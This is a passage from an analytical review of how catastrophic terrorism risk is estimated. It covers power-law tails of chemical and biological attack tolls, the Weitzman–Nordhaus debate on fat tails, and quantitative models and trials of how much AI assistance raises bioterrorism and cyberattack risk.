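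The data do not rule out an exponent of 0.7. The figure of 0.5 matches Clauset and colleagues' 2007 estimate for chemical and biological attacks, which rests on 19 attacks and has a standard error of 0.2. Raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.7, one standard error either side of the estimate, divides the chance of more than 5 billion deaths by about 7,600. The estimate counts people injured as well as killed. The largest of the 19 tolls, 5,012 for the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, consists almost entirely of injuries, and Clauset and colleagues describe it as erroneously high. By the usual formula for estimating the exponent, replacing that toll alone with 1,000 would raise the exponent only from 0.50 to 0.52, which lowers the chance of more than 5 billion deaths by about 40%.

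The starting point is a bigger problem, because the formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a review of 66 biological crimes and terrorist incidents, including hoaxes and threats, only two of which killed anyone. If one incident in 33 is deadly, the yearly risk falls by a factor of 33.

The extrapolation can be checked at a less extreme death toll. With one chemical or biological attack a year and an exponent of 0.5, the chance of at least one attack killing 2,749 or more people in 40 years would be 54%. Clauset and Woodard estimate that the chance of such a chemical or biological attack from 1968 to 2007 was 2.3%, with an interval from zero to 8.5%.

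Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the extrapolation "naive" and offer it only as a rough guide to the order of magnitude. They expect it to be too low in one respect, because data on past attacks don't reflect future technology that could give many more people access to advanced biological weapons. They also use two other methods, a survey of conference participants and a calculation from laboratory accidents. Across the three methods, the estimated extinction risk over a century ranges from 1.6 in a million to 2%.

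### One curve for different weapons

An attack that kills billions would have to work differently from almost every attack in the databases. A self-spreading agent can kill people far from where it is released, whereas a bomb kills people near the explosion. Clauset and colleagues argue that large attacks need no qualitatively different explanation, because large and small ones fit the same distribution. But pooling attacks produced by different processes can also give a smooth distribution, just as mixing easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall.

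The table gives their estimates by weapon, with deaths and injuries added together.

| Weapon | Attacks | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 4,869 | 1.5 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 1.4 |
| Other or unknown, including September 11 | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| Knives | 254 | 1.6 |
| Fire | 133 | 0.9 |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 0.5 |

A mixture of power laws with different exponents is not a power law. Far enough into the tail, the component with the smallest exponent accounts for nearly all attacks, however rare it is among smaller ones. If we extend all six fitted curves, chemical and biological weapons account for most attacks above roughly 12,000 casualties and about 95% of those above a million, although they were used in only 0.2% of recorded attacks. Together, the six curves predict about a hundred times as many attacks with over a million casualties as a single curve fitted to all weapons.

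Splitting the data by mechanism removes the false assumption that bombs and pathogens have the same tail, but the extrapolation remains unreliable because the estimate for the largest attacks depends on 19 events. Those events also mix two mechanisms. The largest, in Tokyo, was a chemical attack, so it is poor evidence about the death toll from a contagious agent.

Deaths from such an agent may not follow a power law, because it could die out after a few infections or spread around the world, with few outcomes in between. In that case, the frequency of attacks that kill 10 or 100 people would be very weak evidence of the frequency of attacks that kill a billion.

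Clauset (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, reports that the power law also fails within geographic regions and within tactics such as assassination and suicide bombing, although it holds within types of weapon and levels of economic development. It therefore does not apply to every group of attacks an analyst might choose.

### Averages that depend on the cap

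If a is 1 or less, the average of a power law is infinite. Death tolls cannot be infinite, so an analyst has to impose a cap, C, and count any larger toll as C. With a minimum of one death, the expected number of deaths per attack is

1 + (C¹⁻ᵃ − 1) / (1 − a)

for any exponent other than 1, and 1 + ln C if a = 1. The table compares a cap of 80 million with one of 8 billion, roughly the world's population.

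| Tail exponent | Expected deaths, cap of 80 million | Expected deaths, cap of 8 billion | Share from attacks that kill over a million (cap of 8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17,900 | 179,000 | 99% |
| 0.7 | 780 | 3,100 | 95% |
| 1 | 19 | 24 | 42% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% |

With an exponent of 1.5, the cap hardly matters, and a long record of ordinary attacks gives a good estimate of the average death toll. With an exponent of 0.5, the average is almost 60,000 times as high, and it grows tenfold when the cap grows a hundredfold. Nearly all the expected deaths then come from the one attack in 1,000 that kills more than a million people.

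An average of past attacks is of little use in that case. The 19 chemical and biological attacks averaged 274 casualties, but the Tokyo attack accounts for 96% of the total, and the other 18 averaged only 11. If the exponent really were 0.5, the true average would depend on attacks larger than any in the record.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that preventing the worst attacks may save more lives than preventing common ones. This follows if the exponent is below 1 and the curve extends far enough. For terrorist attacks in general, the exponent is about 1.4, so most expected deaths come from attacks of sizes that have already happened.

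### When the tail itself is uncertain

Because the exponent is uncertain, using only its best estimate can badly understate the risk. Suppose exponents of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are equally likely. The average chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then about 4 in 10,000, which is 29 times the chance at 0.5. Almost 99% of that average comes from the 0.3 case.

The bootstrap for September 11 showed a mild version of this effect. When Clauset and Woodard re-estimated the cut-off for each artificial record, 15% of the records gave a lower cut-off and a heavier tail, which helped raise the overall chance from 30% to 35%.

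Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that uncertainty about a distribution can give a forecast a power-law tail even when the distribution itself has a thin one. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with a known mean, but an analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from a finite sample. The forecast then has to average over every standard deviation consistent with the data. Large ones are unlikely, but they make extreme outcomes so much more probable that they determine the tail. The average is a Student-t distribution, whose density far from the mean falls as a power of the distance from it.

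If the standard deviation is known, an outcome six standard deviations below the mean has a chance of one in a billion. If the analyst can estimate it only from ten observations, the chance is about one in 15,000. More observations make the tail thinner, but it still follows a power law for any finite number of observations.

In Weitzman's model, the uncertain outcome is the logarithm of future consumption after damage from climate change. With a standard utility function, in which a loss of a given size matters more as consumption approaches zero, the expected value of one extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Weitzman makes it finite by adding a limit similar to the value that economists put on a human life, but for civilisation as a whole, and the results then depend heavily on that limit.

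The economist William Nordhaus disputed how widely this result, known as the Dismal Theorem, applies. He argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that its conditions are too restrictive for many kinds of uncertainty. Weitzman responded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and Nordhaus then set out his objections at more length in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

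If the utility function treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision, which Nordhaus finds absurd. He also shows, in a simplified model, that the expected loss becomes infinite only if the tail is heavy enough relative to the degree of risk aversion.

Nordhaus tested whether real tails are that heavy by fitting power laws to economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls in output of at least 15%, the exponent was 4.2, which is too high for the theorem to apply unless people are far more averse to risk than economists usually find. But for falls of more than 70%, it was 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75 that he considers too small. His data therefore support him least for the largest falls, which matter most for the theorem.

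His other main objection is that a finite upper limit on the uncertain quantity removes the infinity. He uses ice-core records to derive a limit of about 12°C for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had already argued that even if physics limited the temperature, the damage at very high temperatures would remain so uncertain that the loss was practically unlimited.

The death toll of an attack cannot exceed the world population, so expected deaths are finite and Nordhaus's objection to an infinite expectation holds. But Weitzman's concern remains if the exponent is below 1, because the average then depends largely on that limit.

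Nordhaus also separates the size of a risk from its importance for policy. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes don't help anyone choose between policies, however much they add to expected losses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie partly allow for this by assuming that better health systems would cut extinction risk by only 1%, compared with a 20% cut in the risk from smaller biological threats.

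### Where the curve must bend

An uncapped power law with an exponent of 0.5 gives a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 that an attack kills more people than are alive. Most of the 1.4 in 100,000 chance of more than 5 billion deaths therefore comes from impossible death tolls. If we exclude them, the chance of between 5 and 8 billion deaths is only about 0.3 in 100,000. If we count them as killing everyone, as a cap does, the chance of more than 5 billion deaths stays at 1.4 in 100,000, but four out of five such attacks kill the entire population. Neither choice is very plausible, and the real curve probably drops below the power law before it reaches the world population.

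Millett and Snyder-Beattie list several reasons to expect a bend. A disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and evade countermeasures, and deadlier natural diseases often spread less well. But they cite Native American peoples who lost 86% to 98% of their population to diseases from Europe, so very high death rates are possible, at least in small groups without immunity.

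A simple way to represent the bend is to multiply the share of attacks above x by exp(−x/L), where L is roughly the death toll at which the curve starts to fall much faster. With an exponent of 0.5 and L at a billion, this factor cuts the chance of more than 5 billion deaths about 150-fold, and the expected number of deaths per attack is about 56,000. Lowering L to a million makes that chance practically zero and reduces the expected number to about 1,800.

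The attack data are not enough to distinguish these cases. With L at a million, the bend would reduce the share of attacks above 5,012 casualties, the largest recorded toll for a chemical or biological attack, by only 0.5%, which is too small a change to detect with 19 attacks. The earthquake engineers' hazard curves also bend at the rare end, but the engineers can use the physics of faults to estimate where. For biological attacks, an estimate of L has to come from knowledge of how diseases spread and how people respond to them, because the death tolls of past attacks contain almost no information about L.

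## Estimates of AI-assisted attacks

Death tolls from past attacks cannot show how much a new technology changes the risk, so researchers who study AI misuse make separate estimates for the actors and for the steps of an attack, as Bunn did for nuclear terrorism. They sort actors into a few classes and give each class an average chance of success.

### A six-parameter model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or a very small group causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. The model leaves out states and larger groups. For each class of actor it multiplies six numbers:

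deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Laboratory success is the share of a class who could do the technical work in good conditions, with nobody trying to stop them. Operational success is the share of those people who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as getting supplies and avoiding the police. Willingness is the share who would make a serious attempt in a given year.

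Two test results define the main AI scenario. In the first, the share of science graduates who can complete a key laboratory task within three months is ten percentage points higher with AI. In the second, graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. The table gives Righetti's central values, and its last two rows give a new calculation of who would carry out the successful attacks.

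| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success, now and with AI | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Willing to try each year, per million, now | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Willing to try each year, per million, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
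| Share of successful attacks now | 74% | 19% | 6% |
| Share of successful attacks with AI | 21% | 60% | 18% |

Righetti assumes that every release has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, regardless of who is behind it. Multiplying his central values gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of 0.16% now and 1.1% with AI, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% from his simulations. With AI, the risk is about seven times higher, and the likely perpetrator is a science graduate rather than a biology PhD.

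Righetti assumes that operational success stays the same because two effects cancel out, so the planning help has no visible effect on the numbers. AI makes the practical obstacles easier to overcome, but it also lets less able people get through the laboratory stage, and they are worse at the steps that follow. The same selection effect made simple multiplication overstate uplift in the earlier ten-step chain. Righetti accounts for it by judgment instead of calculating it.

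The summary tables also label operational success as the share who would be "caught or stopped", although the calculation treats it as the share who get through. Taking the label literally gives almost the same total, 0.18% a year, but PhDs would then carry out only a third of the successful attacks instead of three quarters. A model's total can therefore be reasonable even when its breakdown by type of attacker is badly wrong.

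### Which input matters most

The ten-point rise among science graduates accounts for only part of the sevenfold increase. Righetti also doubles the PhDs' laboratory success, raises everyone else's tenfold, and doubles willingness outside the PhD class, reasoning that people are more likely to try something they expect to work. The next table shows the effect of making these changes one at a time.

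| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic multiplies by |
|---|---|
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 2.9 |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 1.7 |
| Everyone else's laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 1.6 |
| Willingness doubles among graduates and everyone else | 1.3 |
| All three laboratory changes | 4.2 |
| All four changes | 7.0 |

The laboratory trial's result alone would raise the yearly chance from 0.15% to about 0.44%. The rest of the increase to 1% depends on assumptions that the trial would not test.

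Graduates' laboratory success is the most important input for the increase, but it matters much less for the current risk. Moving it across Righetti's whole 90% range, from 0.1% to 4%, less than doubles today's yearly chance of an epidemic if the other inputs keep their central values. The willingness of PhDs has a far greater effect. Moving it across its range, from 0.03 to 3 per million, raises the yearly chance from 0.05% to 1.2%. Righetti names PhD willingness and the severity of epidemics as the main sources of uncertainty. Severity does not affect the chance of an epidemic, but its range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths changes the death toll a hundredfold.

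Changing assumptions together can affect the estimate more than changing any one alone. When Righetti raises only the graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, the model gives fewer than 10,000 deaths a year. When he raises only their willingness, to one per million, it gives fewer than 33,000. Both changes together give more than 100,000, because the model multiplies ability by willingness. Nobody has a way to measure willingness that is comparable to the laboratory trials that can measure ability.

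The headline result is an increase of 12,000 expected deaths a year, from 2,000 to 14,000, which Righetti values at about $100 billion. The 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of the simulations, and the averages are much higher because a few simulations give very large death tolls. If the results are roughly lognormal, as the published ranges suggest, the averages are about 8,000 and 58,000, so expected deaths in the usual sense would rise by about 50,000 a year. A cost-benefit analysis should use this average increase, though the medians are suitable for describing a typical result.

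### The reviewers' estimates

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. Brackets show 90% ranges.

| | Yearly chance now | Yearly chance with AI | Deaths a year now | Deaths a year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
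| Specialists only | 0.2% | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The specialists' median for deaths rises by 40%, while Righetti's rises sevenfold. The web summary, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives an increase from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths a year. These figures are closer to the reviewers' than to the author's.

The reviewers disagreed more than their ranges suggest, because each end of a range is a median of individual answers. For some inputs, individual reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. The similar medians are weak support for Righetti's estimates, since the reviewers had read his reasoning and numbers first. He acknowledges this problem and compares the results with a separate survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters who had not seen his estimates. Their answers on laboratory success spanned several orders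 of magnitude.

Some of the reviewers' objections would change the likely perpetrator as well as the expected number of deaths. Several thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to turn to violence, while two argued the opposite. Others questioned whether operational success can be separated from laboratory success. One expected biologists with a PhD to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates, whereas the model assumes that epidemics are equally severe whoever starts them. If the factor is 100, PhD biologists account for 96% of expected deaths even with AI. Total expected deaths then only double in the AI scenario, because nearly all the increase comes from the PhD biologists' improved laboratory success.

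### What a class average hides

Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 model has a continuous range of capability, while Righetti's has three classes. The most capable actor in Righetti's model is an average biology PhD, with a 20% chance of laboratory success. Far more capable people are averaged into that class, although they are the likely perpetrators in Sandberg and Nelson's model.

Righetti derives one of his inputs, laboratory success, from a continuous distribution of how long would-be attackers would persist. He estimates that among those who put in at least a month, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. The share halves each time the period doubles, so persistence follows a power law with a tail exponent of about 1.

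In the survey, the median forecast of a graduate's chance of success rises from 0.8% after three months to 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. At least up to six months, the chance of success grows faster than the number of people still trying falls, so people who keep going for a year or more account for 63% of the expected successes among graduates. Righetti concludes that to produce a large uplift, AI would have to help people within three to six months, since few would work for longer.

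He then reduces all this to one average for the class. Determined people may also be better at overcoming the practical obstacles, so he uses his judgment to raise the estimate of operational success. The possible error is limited because the model has few steps. With operational success at 26%, even perfect success among those who pass the laboratory stage would only about quadruple the graduates' risk. In the earlier six-step example, averaging at every step understated the risk by a factor of more than 3,000.

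A trial result can hide the same kind of variation. Suppose AI raises success at one task from 1% to 11% in a trial, and a second, equally hard task follows. If every participant now has an 11% chance at each task, 1.2% complete both. If AI has instead made 11% of participants able to do such tasks every time and left the rest unable to do them, 11% complete both. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by having each participant repeat the task or attempt several different ones.

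### Cyberattacks step by step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks on computer systems, from simple email fraud to espionage by states. Each has the same form:

yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

The steps in these estimates come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 groups. In the model, an attacker either passes or fails each step and has to pass all of them to succeed. Attackers fall into five levels, from amateurs to the most capable states.

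Murray and colleagues first used past incidents and expert review to estimate each risk without AI assistance to attackers. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Nine human experts answered for one of the nine risk models, and language models simulating experts supplied the other estimates. Where the two sets of estimates could be compared, the probabilities were similar, but the language models predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers.

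The best AI systems at the time of the study raised the total risk in seven of the nine models. No single factor explained the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The choice of attacks limits how far those findings extend. Murray and colleagues kept only attacks where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so seven out of nine is not an estimate for cyberattacks in general. They also removed combinations they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. A sigmoid would give those amateurs a small chance of success, which AI might increase greatly, but a model that leaves them out cannot show any such increase. Each model has only one level of actor, so amateurs and states never attempt the same attack, and the results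 don't show who would be likely to carry out a particular attack.

Murray and colleagues describe the pass-or-fail rule as a simplification. It ignores both partial success and steps that help an attacker but are not essential. They also ask experts for one probability to cover every use of a method during an attack, although a method that has worked once is more likely to work again on the same network. Their two benchmarks test technical skills, so they provide little evidence about steps that depend on deceiving people. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous capabilities, so the result estimates risk without effective safeguards.

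*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* has a similar cyber model with five tiers of attacker. It estimates that a publicly available system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, would cause about $68 billion in extra damage a year. The two least capable tiers account for 73% of this, mostly through fraud and common malware, because their attacks are short and very frequent. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that the large share for weak actors follows from how it chose to divide the baseline damage between kinds of attack.

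### Easy steps and hard steps

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* models biological attacks as a chain of six stages but gives no overall estimate because there is too little evidence. It distinguishes stages that mainly require information from those that require materials or hands-on skill. It argues that even very large AI help with the information stages may do little to change the overall chance of a successful attack as long as the physical stages remain very hard.

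Because the probabilities of passing each step multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the chance of completing the chain, however hard the other steps are. Help with an easy step achieves little mainly because there is little room for improvement. Suppose an actor has an 80% chance of passing each of two steps and a 0.1% chance of passing a third. Making both easy steps certain raises the chance of completing the chain from 0.064% to 0.1%, or by about half. Raising the chance of passing the hard step from 0.1% to 1% makes completing the chain ten times as likely.

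For a novice, however, an information step may not be easy. If the chances of passing the three steps are 5%, 80% and 0.1%, making success at the first step certain multiplies the overall chance by 20. The result is only 0.08%, because the chance of completing a chain cannot exceed the chance of passing its hardest step. A hard step therefore limits the absolute risk but still allows a large proportional increase. When actors differ in ability, the selection effect also reduces the gain.

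According to the paper, a hard step may protect less than it seems to. An attacker may have several routes through the same stage. If each of five independent routes works 10% of the time, an attacker who can try them all succeeds 41% of the time. AI design tools and laboratory automation may also turn physical obstacles into problems that software can solve. The paper therefore treats the protection from hard steps as temporary and recommends watching the physical stages for signs of change.

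The biological model captures differences between tiers of actor by giving each tier its own stage probabilities. Actors within a tier also differ, and the paper leaves open whether the experts' estimates would account for this. The paper's cyber model uses the same stage probabilities for every tier and ignores the correlation between stages.

### Three kinds of uplift

Murray and colleagues divide uplift by its effect on attacks: a higher chance of success, more attempts, or larger and better-defended targets. Separating three ways a tool can change the chain of steps itself helps show which actors benefit. The tool can raise the weakest actors to some minimum level, multiply everyone's capability, or remove a step.

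The next table compares them in a new calculation with a power law and log-scale step curves. The tail exponent and the steepness are both 1, the minimum capability is 1, and each of the five steps has a difficulty of 100. Actors are grouped by their capability before the tool arrives. Weak actors have a capability below 10 and make up 90% of the population, middling actors (10 to 100) make up 9%, and strong actors make up the remaining 1%.

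| Successes per million actors | Weak | Middling | Strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.2 | 156 | 2,344 | 2,500 |
| Everyone raised to at least 10 | 5.6 | 156 | 2,344 | 2,505 |
| Everyone raised to at least 50 | 3,704 | 455 | 2,344 | 6,502 |
| Everyone's capability multiplied by 10 | 1,561 | 15,513 | 7,925 | 25,000 |
| One of the five steps removed | 2.5 | 414 | 2,917 | 3,333 |

Raising the weakest actors' capability to 10 makes them succeed over 30 times as often but barely changes the total. Raising it to 50, still half the difficulty of each step, makes them the most likely perpetrators. A tool may therefore help novices a great deal in test after test without adding much risk, and then a further improvement of the same kind may suddenly add a lot.

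Middling actors gain about two thirds of the additional successes when everyone's capability is multiplied, because they were numerous and not far below the level they needed. The tenfold rise in the total follows from the scaling rule for difficulty, because multiplying capability by ten has the same effect as dividing every difficulty by ten.

Removing a step helps weak actors most in proportion, making their successes about 15 times as common. But strong actors account for more than two thirds of the additional successes, because they had a real chance of passing the other steps and sometimes failed this one. Removing the only hard step in a chain has a far larger effect, as in the earlier example, where successes rose about 310-fold.

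Righetti's AI scenario lies between the first two kinds. It raises the graduates' chance of laboratory success from 1% to 11%, which multiplies their odds by about 12. The same factor would raise PhDs from 20% to 75%, but Righetti raises them only to 40%. His reason, that specialists already know much of what an AI system could teach them, is plausible, but specialists may also be better at using its advice and spotting its mistakes. A trial that includes only novices cannot show which effect is larger.

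### The novice trial

The most direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed a series of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Because there were so few successes, the 95% interval for AI's effect on the success rate is wide, from about 10 percentage points lower to 7 points higher. If the tasks are comparable with those in Righetti's scenario, the AI systems in the trial probably fell short of his ten-point threshold. But the result is also consistent with AI nearly tripling the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had.

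The group without AI also had a higher success rate than Righetti assumed for science graduates (6.6% compared with 1%). The two figures are not fully comparable, because his 1% allows for the many people who would give up early. If the true starting rate is higher, a ten-point rise still adds about 0.3 percentage points of absolute risk a year in his model, but the proportional increase is smaller.

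The trial used systems from mid-2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that scores on a written test of practical virology knowledge rose from about 35% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to about 52% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Human experts score about 22%. The null result with the older systems is therefore weak evidence about current ones. But the older systems already outscored the experts, and Hong and colleagues still found no clear benefit in the laboratory, so higher test scores are also weak evidence that newer systems would help novices there.

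Other trials suggest a larger benefit. Anthropic found that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as those without it, and that the ratio was 1.97 with Opus 4.5. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the ratios were reported without confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be due to chance. Writing a protocol is also an information task, so a large benefit there and little or none in hands-on work would fit the distinction between easy and hard steps. However, no single trial has compared the two kinds of work with the same people and the same AI system.

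Even a clear laboratory result would cover only one input in Righetti's model. It would not show how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could avoid detection, or how much AI helps those who are already skilled.

### States, groups and lone actors

People who study biological risk still disagree about which actors matter most. One estimate from an online forum attributes 65–95% of catastrophic biological risk to non-state actors. Hersman and Nelson, in the article that Mauroni quotes, warn that lone actors get too much attention compared with states and terrorist groups.

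These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "non-state" covers both a single attacker and a wealthy sect. If groups account for 70% of the risk, states for 20% and lone actors for 10%, the forum estimate is right and Hersman and Nelson's warning is also reasonable. The two would conflict only if most of the non-state share came from individuals. The historical record cannot establish the shares, because no deliberate attack has caused an epidemic on this scale.

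Righetti focuses on lone actors because he thinks AI would change their prospects most, though he does not claim they are the greatest danger overall. He cites an assessment by 12 experts that puts the chance of success at the technical work at 0–5% for novices, 40–50% for somewhat capable groups and 55–75% for highly skilled individuals. A group with a 45% chance could at most slightly more than double it, while a novice's chance could grow many times over.

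The type of actor with the largest proportional uplift may account for less than half of the added risk. If AI multiplies the risk from lone actors by seven, as in Righetti's scenario, and doubles the risk from groups and states, lone actors account for most of the increase only if they make up more than a seventh of today's risk. If their current share is 10%, lone actors add 60% of today's total risk, while groups and states add 90%.

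The assumption that AI would double the risk from groups is a guess. A group may already be able to do most of the technical work, but AI could still replace specialists the group would otherwise have to recruit, leaving fewer people who might inform on it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that many current biological evaluations measure how much AI helps novices rather than experts. Modellers therefore have better data on how much AI helps lone beginners than on how much it helps the groups and states that Hersman and Nelson consider neglected.
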